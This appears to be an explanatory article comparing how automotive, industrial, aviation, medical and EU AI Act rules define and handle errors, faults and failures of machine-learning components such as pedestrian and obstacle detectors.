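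In one classification, a lane edge that the system places too far away because of unforeseen sensor errors is "expected with error", and a missed pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background is "unexpected with error". The pedestrian case is debatable, because developers who measure a miss rate of 2% expect the detector to miss some people, though not this particular person. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Better training data and objectives can prevent hazards that developers know about, whereas unexpected hazards require monitors and backup systems that work while the car is driving.

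Smith and colleagues apply their limits to single outputs. For a lane-keeping system, this works only if someone also decides how long an error may last, since a car hardly moves sideways in a thirtieth of a second. The limits can also apply to a whole sequence. In the WISE-ADS simulation, a 95% requirement would allow two misses in 56 frames. A detector that missed 10 frames would have failed it, although collisions began only at 24 misses.

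### Do rates hide the errors that matter?

In a detector's overall miss rate, a missed pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as a missed pedestrian in front of the car. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that missing the first may pose negligible risk, while missing the second can be catastrophic. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) notes that a missed speed limit sign matters less on an empty road than on a busy one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that systematically connects the safety requirements of a whole system with those of its learned components.

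One answer is to count only the errors that could affect safety. Hawkins partly does this by requiring detection only for signs on the planned path and within 80 metres. Engineers can also set separate error rates for different conditions, as in the calculation for heavy rain at night. But narrower categories have less test data, and a person on the pavement may be in the road two seconds later.

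A safety requirement can also limit how long an error may last. Shahbeigi and colleagues set such a limit for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane at 31 m/s (112 km/h). The system's estimate of the car's sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. The probability of breaking this limit must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The requirement allows isolated errors of any size but restricts sustained errors that could steer the car out of its lane.

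The model's allowable error rate depends on how errors in successive frames are related. The target is a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of getting 143 frames wrong in a row. If the errors were independent, the model could be wrong in 86% of frames, because 0.86¹⁴³ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If one wrong frame always led to another, the model could be wrong in only 0.00000006% of frames.

Shahbeigi and colleagues assume something in between, with an error probability that grows by 5% from each frame to the next, and arrive at a limit of 2.7%. Multiplying 143 such probabilities gives this figure, but from about the 76th frame onwards the values exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The limit is therefore better treated as a rough safety margin than as a prediction.

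They then relax the limit to 11.1%, citing other safeguards and test results, and require the model to be right in at least 88.9% of cases. This is again an average. Their other limits imply a camera that delivers 100 frames a second. At that rate, a model that was wrong for 144 frames in a row every 13 seconds would meet the accuracy requirement but repeatedly break the limit on duration. That limit still applies to the component as a whole, but developers who test the model only against its accuracy target would not notice the problem.

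A practical reason for falling back on averages is that testers can measure them. In a test of whole sequences, each approach to a stop sign counts once, however many frames it contains. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than 0.5% of signs, testers need about 600 signs without a miss, or 3,000 miles of driving at 200 signs per 1,000 miles. If they wrongly treated the frames as independent, they would think 11 signs were enough. Driving 3,000 miles is feasible, but confirming a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in the same way would take more than 600 million hours. Engineers therefore have to combine frame-by-frame measurements with assumptions about dependence, and errors in those assumptions make the result less reliable.

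Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that no failure rate can deal with systematic failures, which a particular input or a gap in the training data triggers every time. They want developers to eliminate these failures and to repeat the safety process whenever validation reveals a reproducible one. Taken literally, this rule is impossible to satisfy, because every mistake a trained model makes on a recorded image is reproducible. The rule makes more sense for failures with a pattern engineers can describe, such as a model that never detects yellow lane markings.

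Even a requirement that correctly describes the dangerous sequences applies only to one design of the rest of the car. A team working on a system like WISE-ADS might shorten the tracker's memory from nine frames to three so that imaginary objects disappear sooner. By the original model's estimate, this would reduce the number of consecutive misses the car can safely tolerate from 16 to 10. An unchanged detector that sometimes misses 12 frames in a row would then become dangerous.

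## How do standards outside the car industry define these errors?

A factory could use a detector like the car's to stop a robot arm whenever somebody walks within its reach. A long run of missed frames would be just as dangerous there, but ISO's standards for cars would not apply. The engineers would follow IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it. For the learned part, they could consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Aircraft makers, medical suppliers and software companies use other documents, some of which define an "error" as something only a person can make.

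### Industrial safety

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) points out that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of good professional practice. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

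The document defines 17 terms, including "systematic failure", for which it uses the IEC's wording, but it doesn't define "fault", "error" or "failure" alone. Engineers can use the IEC's definitions for those, as Mariani (2023) did in slides on the same subject, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. The document doesn't always follow the IEC's usage, though, and one passage pairs "random failures" with "systematic errors", where the IEC would have written "systematic failures".

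TR 5469 comes closest to describing a wrong output from a sound component when it discusses attacks. Some malicious inputs disrupt the software itself, for example by overflowing its memory. Others, such as stickers that cause a camera system to misread an object, make the model calculate a wrong answer while the software runs normally. Existing security standards deal with the first kind but are not sufficient for the second. The man in the poncho affected the car's detector in the second way, though he meant no harm.

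TR 5469 mostly uses the word "uncertainty" for mistakes not caused by an attacker. It describes a new type of uncertainty that comes from incompletely defined surroundings and is beyond the scope of current safety assessments. It refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations but doesn't adopt that standard's terms.

TR 5469 also describes concept drift, in which an output becomes wrong although neither the model nor its input has changed. Suppose a model calculates how close an operator may come to a machine that takes 0.3 seconds to stop. An operator walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 metres in that time, so an answer of 0.5 metres is safe. The factory then speeds up the machine, which now takes 0.5 seconds to stop, and the operator covers 0.8 metres in that time. The model still answers 0.5 metres, which is now an error because the correct answer has changed.

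In a factory, it is sometimes possible to establish the correct value without defining what counts as a person. TR 5469 mentions that some standards for protective sensors divide person detection into smaller functions. These standards may require, for instance, that a certain number of pixels or measurements return a value within a given tolerance, whatever software produces it. Such a requirement suits a robot better than a car, because it is acceptable for a robot to stop for a cardboard box too, while a car must not brake hard for a plastic bag.

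### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which depends on what the AI does in or around the safety system. The examples below are for the factory robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A detector stops the robot when it finds a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A model reports that the camera lens may be dirty |
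| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates the rules for stopping the robot |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A model suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model plans the robot's movements |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer counts finished parts |

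The technology class depends on how well engineers can show that the AI is safe. They can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, no suitable methods are known. One component can contain technology of several classes. For example, a neural network's program libraries may be Class I while the trained network that uses them is Class II or III.

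Neither scale classifies wrong outputs, but the usage level helps show what a wrong output can do. At level A1, a person the AI fails to detect may walk into a moving robot. At level C, a poor plan makes the safety system act more often. Suppose a conventional light barrier fails to stop the robot one in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the planner brings the robot near people ten times a year, the barrier will fail about once in 100 years. If planning errors raise that to 50 times a year, it will fail about once in 20 years, although the barrier is as reliable as before.

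### Fault models for AI

A fault model is a simplified list of what can go wrong in each part of a system, which engineers use to work out the consequences systematically. One entry can cover several physical causes. For a memory chip, "a digit has the wrong value" covers both a particle strike and a worn-out cell. TR 5469 refers engineers to existing fault models for the hardware that runs AI.

For machine learning, it names four areas to examine instead of offering such a list: the datasets, the model, the learning process, and the connection between model development and the wider safety work. Engineers have to produce the entries themselves, for example with guide words, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do for braking. For the labels in a dataset, "no" suggests a missing label, "more" a box that is too large, and "other than" the wrong class. The entry "missing label" would then cover cases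 where an annotator overlooked a person, a labelling guide excluded people in wheelchairs, or a bug deleted some of the boxes.

Much like Salay and colleagues, this approach treats a gap in the training data as a fault in the component's development. Under ISO 21448, the same gap would more likely lead to a functional insufficiency. TR 5469 goes further in an annex that interprets IEC 61508's software techniques for AI. Under "fault detection", the annex suggests checking whether the surroundings have changed or contain new kinds of objects. If the factory introduces yellow overalls that are new to the detector, the check would report a "fault" even though every part of the detector is as its developers intended.

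The broad usage may do little harm in a monitor, which should slow the robot down in either case. It would be misleading in a maintenance record, because replacing the camera would not solve the problem.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin objects to the way TR 5469 divides an AI subsystem. In the wording he quotes, a model holds the knowledge and an algorithm uses it to make inferences, such as predictions. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so engineers can often check it with the methods of IEC 61508. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm queries.

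Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the commands to the aircraft's controls. One aim was to let the pilot keep flying normally if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Such a controller doesn't query a model of the aircraft, because its designers decide in advance what information it will receive. It also outputs commands instead of predictions, and it contains the neural network. Wrong commands may cause harm directly, so the controller is nothing like a software library. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

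The published text differs from the one Ladkin quotes. It describes AI as a model combined with parameters, such as a neural network's weights. The parameters hold the knowledge, and the model uses them to calculate an output. NASA's controller fits this description reasonably well, and Ladkin acknowledges that prediction was only an example of an output. The published text also omits a statement that the algorithm "does not play a functional safety role", and it defines "AI model", a term Ladkin expected to find among the definitions. The new wording therefore resolves part of his objection, whether or not it was intended as a reply.

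His conclusion still holds for controllers that keep learning in flight, but for a different reason. At usage levels A1 to C, the classification table allows learning only during development, so a controller that keeps learning could be used only at level D, where it would have no effect on safety. Elsewhere, however, the document only advises engineers to consider such systems very carefully before using them at levels A to C, which implies that this use is allowed.

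Ladkin proposes assessing models by three properties. A model is precise if questions in its subject area have definite answers, and vague to the extent that they don't. It is accurate if its answers agree with the real world, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. A network that sorts medical scans into "normal" and "anomalous" is vague but may be accurate. Doctors can judge its accuracy only from expert opinion and from what later happens to the patients.

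This helps define an error because it separates wrong answers from questions that have no definite answer. It is less helpful for deciding which errors are tolerable. Ladkin would require an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating range, and no pedestrian detector could meet that standard. He leaves open how his three properties relate to risk, which he calls "the big question".

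### The planned successor

ISO and the IEC are preparing TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements. On 6 May 2024 they cancelled a planned single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and registered the first part of a series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, that Part 1 will include requirements on terminology and is meant for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 1 could therefore supply the definitions of fault and error that TR 5469 lacks.

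Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* consists of examples, and the comment period for its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that national standards bodies review, so the text can still change considerably.

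One contributor to *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 mailing-list discussion, complained of developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". The contributor wanted developers to manage their requirements and prove their concept is valid, and said the work on TS 22440 was moving in that direction.

### Aviation and software engineering

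Aviation engineers use the terms error, fault and failure in a different order. ARP4754A, SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, which have since been revised, follows the official guidance on certifying large aeroplanes. It defines an error as an omission or incorrect action by a crew member or maintenance worker, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A fault is the manifestation of an error in a system, and it may lead to a failure. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures.

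Software engineers often use the words in the same way, but their international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, lists several meanings of "error". One is a human action that produces an incorrect result. Another is the IEC's definition, the difference between a computed value and the correct one.

| Event | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 | Aviation, and "error" as a human action in software engineering |
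|---|---|---|
| A programmer types the column and row in the wrong order | Cause of the fault | Error |
| The program contains the wrong line | Fault | Fault |
| The wrong position is in memory | Error | No separate term |
| The detector delivers the wrong position | Failure | Failure |

An aviation engineer who reports "an error in the detector" may therefore mean a mistake made months ago, while a car engineer using the same words may mean an incorrect value that lasted a fraction of a second.

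The aviation meaning works well for conventional programs, in which somebody can usually find the mistake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* treats all software failures as systematic, which is consistent with this meaning. Aviation engineers calculate probabilities for equipment failures but not for development errors. A catastrophic equipment failure must be extremely improbable, which means roughly one in a billion flight hours. For development errors, engineers instead give each function a development assurance level from A to E, according to how serious its failure would be, and the level determines how rigorously they have to work.

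Suppose a camera system warns pilots about obstacles on the runway and misses a fuel truck. If the requirements included fuel trucks but nobody collected any images of them, the developers made an error. If they collected suitable images, followed every procedure and still ended up with a network that misses one truck in 100, it is hard to say that anyone made an error. "Failure" doesn't fit well either, because the aviation definition refers to a component that can no longer function as intended, and this network never recognised that truck. But the definition also includes malfunctions, so an engineer could argue that the miss is a failure. In Pai's system for "No Entry" signs, missed signs count against the component's permitted probability of failure.

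In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps the traditional meaning of an error as a mistake in development, such as mislabelling a dataset. The guidance introduces "learning assurance", a set of planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. As part of learning assurance, developers also have to show that the system reaches a stated level of performance and generalises, meaning that it works on data it did not learn from. Missing one truck in 100 counts as a matter of performance. Developers have to correct the errors they find, but they may leave such misses in the product if the aircraft can tolerate them.

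SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. The draft groups a trained model with the conventional hardware and software around it as a "machine learning constituent", much as ISO/PAS 8800 does with its AI system. Developers would apply existing aviation standards to the conventional parts and new processes to the data and the model. As in EASA's guidance, most of their work would be preventing and finding development mistakes, and their performance measurements would have to account for the wrong outputs that remain.

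### Medicine

Doctors have long used tests that sometimes give wrong results even when nothing is broken, and they too call these errors false negatives and false positives. A test's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies.

Researchers count these errors against a reference standard, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The standard may be a single test or a combination of methods, including later follow-up. If researchers compare a new test with a less reliable method, the FDA tells them in its statistical guidance to report "agreement" rather than sensitivity.

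The errors counted can depend heavily on the reference used to judge the software. Suppose CT scans confirm that 100 patients each have a lung nodule, and software finds 92 of the nodules on ordinary X-rays. Its sensitivity is 92%. A panel of radiologists looks at the same X-rays and sees only 80 of the nodules, 78 of which the software also found. Measured against the panel, the software finds 97.5% of the nodules, but the other 14 real nodules it found count as false alarms because the panel missed them.

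A false negative is not automatically a malfunction. Under US medical device reporting rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in its labelling. If the label claims 92% sensitivity, one missed nodule does not contradict it. If the software missed nodules in ten of the next 50 patients who had them, the manufacturer would have good reason to suspect a malfunction, because a product with 92% sensitivity would miss ten or more only about 0.6% of the time. The phrase "perform as intended" is harder to apply, because the software's purpose is to find nodules and a lawyer could argue that any miss falls short of it.

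Manufacturers must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. They must also report any death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, even if the device did not malfunction. The rules list inadequate design, poor labelling and user error among the possible causes of such harm. If a patient dies because a doctor relied on the software and did not order a scan, the manufacturer must report the death even if the software performed as labelled.

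ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, also requires manufacturers to identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions. If a device misses a nodule while working as designed, that is a hazard in normal conditions. Medical manufacturers therefore didn't need a separate standard like ISO 21448 to cover this kind of harm.

EU law has a more exact term, "expected erroneous results", for laboratory tests, which include software that examines images of tissue samples. Manufacturers normally have to report every serious incident, but the regulation on these tests exempts expected erroneous results that the manufacturer has clearly documented and quantified. Manufacturers must still monitor how often such results occur and report a significant increase. The regulation on other medical devices, which covers the X-ray software, exempts expected side effects but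 has no equivalent category for erroneous results.

The exemption is one of the few legal rules written for a product that is expected to be wrong at a known rate. It also gives manufacturers a reason to measure that rate honestly. If they claim too low a rate, the exemption doesn't cover the additional errors, because they weren't documented.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, but defines none of these terms. It also requires datasets to be as free of errors as possible, where "errors" presumably refers to things like wrong labels.

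The Act's introductory text lists errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations as examples of limitations that can lead to harmful behaviour. "Limitations" is broad enough to include a functional insufficiency. The man in the poncho could count as an unexpected situation in the car's surroundings, and the object list that omits him could count as an error within the system. The Act therefore seems to require resilience to missed detections, but a court would have to decide how much resilience is enough.

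The Act also leaves "malfunctioning" undefined, although the duty to report depends partly on it. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm, including death or serious damage to a person's health. Because an incident counts even without a malfunction, a provider would find it hard to justify not reporting a fatal missed detection by arguing that the system worked as designed. Providers must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. Investigators can use that figure to judge the system's overall performance, but, as with the nodules, it doesn't determine whether a single miss is a malfunction.

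### One missed finding in each vocabulary

Suppose a trained model misses something in an image that a specialist would have noticed, such as a person near a robot, a truck on a runway, a lung nodule or abnormal cells in a tissue sample. The computer and the code work as designed, no one can identify a mistake in development, and the model's overall miss rate is within the limit its developers stated.

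| Vocabulary | Label for the missed finding | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 | AI error caused by a functional insufficiency | Record the known insufficiency and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Industry: IEC 61508 and TR 5469 | Failure if the safety function had to detect this person, and probably a systematic one | Change the design or the operating procedures; TR 5469 adds only advice |
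| Aviation: ARP4754A and EASA's guidance | Not an error, and only arguably a failure | Show that the system meets its performance and safety targets despite such misses |
| Medical devices: US rules | False negative, but not clearly a malfunction | Report it if it may have contributed to a death or serious injury; otherwise decide whether it was a reportable malfunction |
| Laboratory tests: EU rules | Expected erroneous result, if documented and quantified | Monitor the rate and report a significant increase |
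| Software engineering: ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | Error in the sense of a wrong value, but not in the sense of a human action | None from the vocabulary itself; any duty comes from a contract or standard that uses it |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Probably an error, possibly malfunctioning; the Act defines neither | Make the system resilient to such errors, and report any that lead to serious harm |
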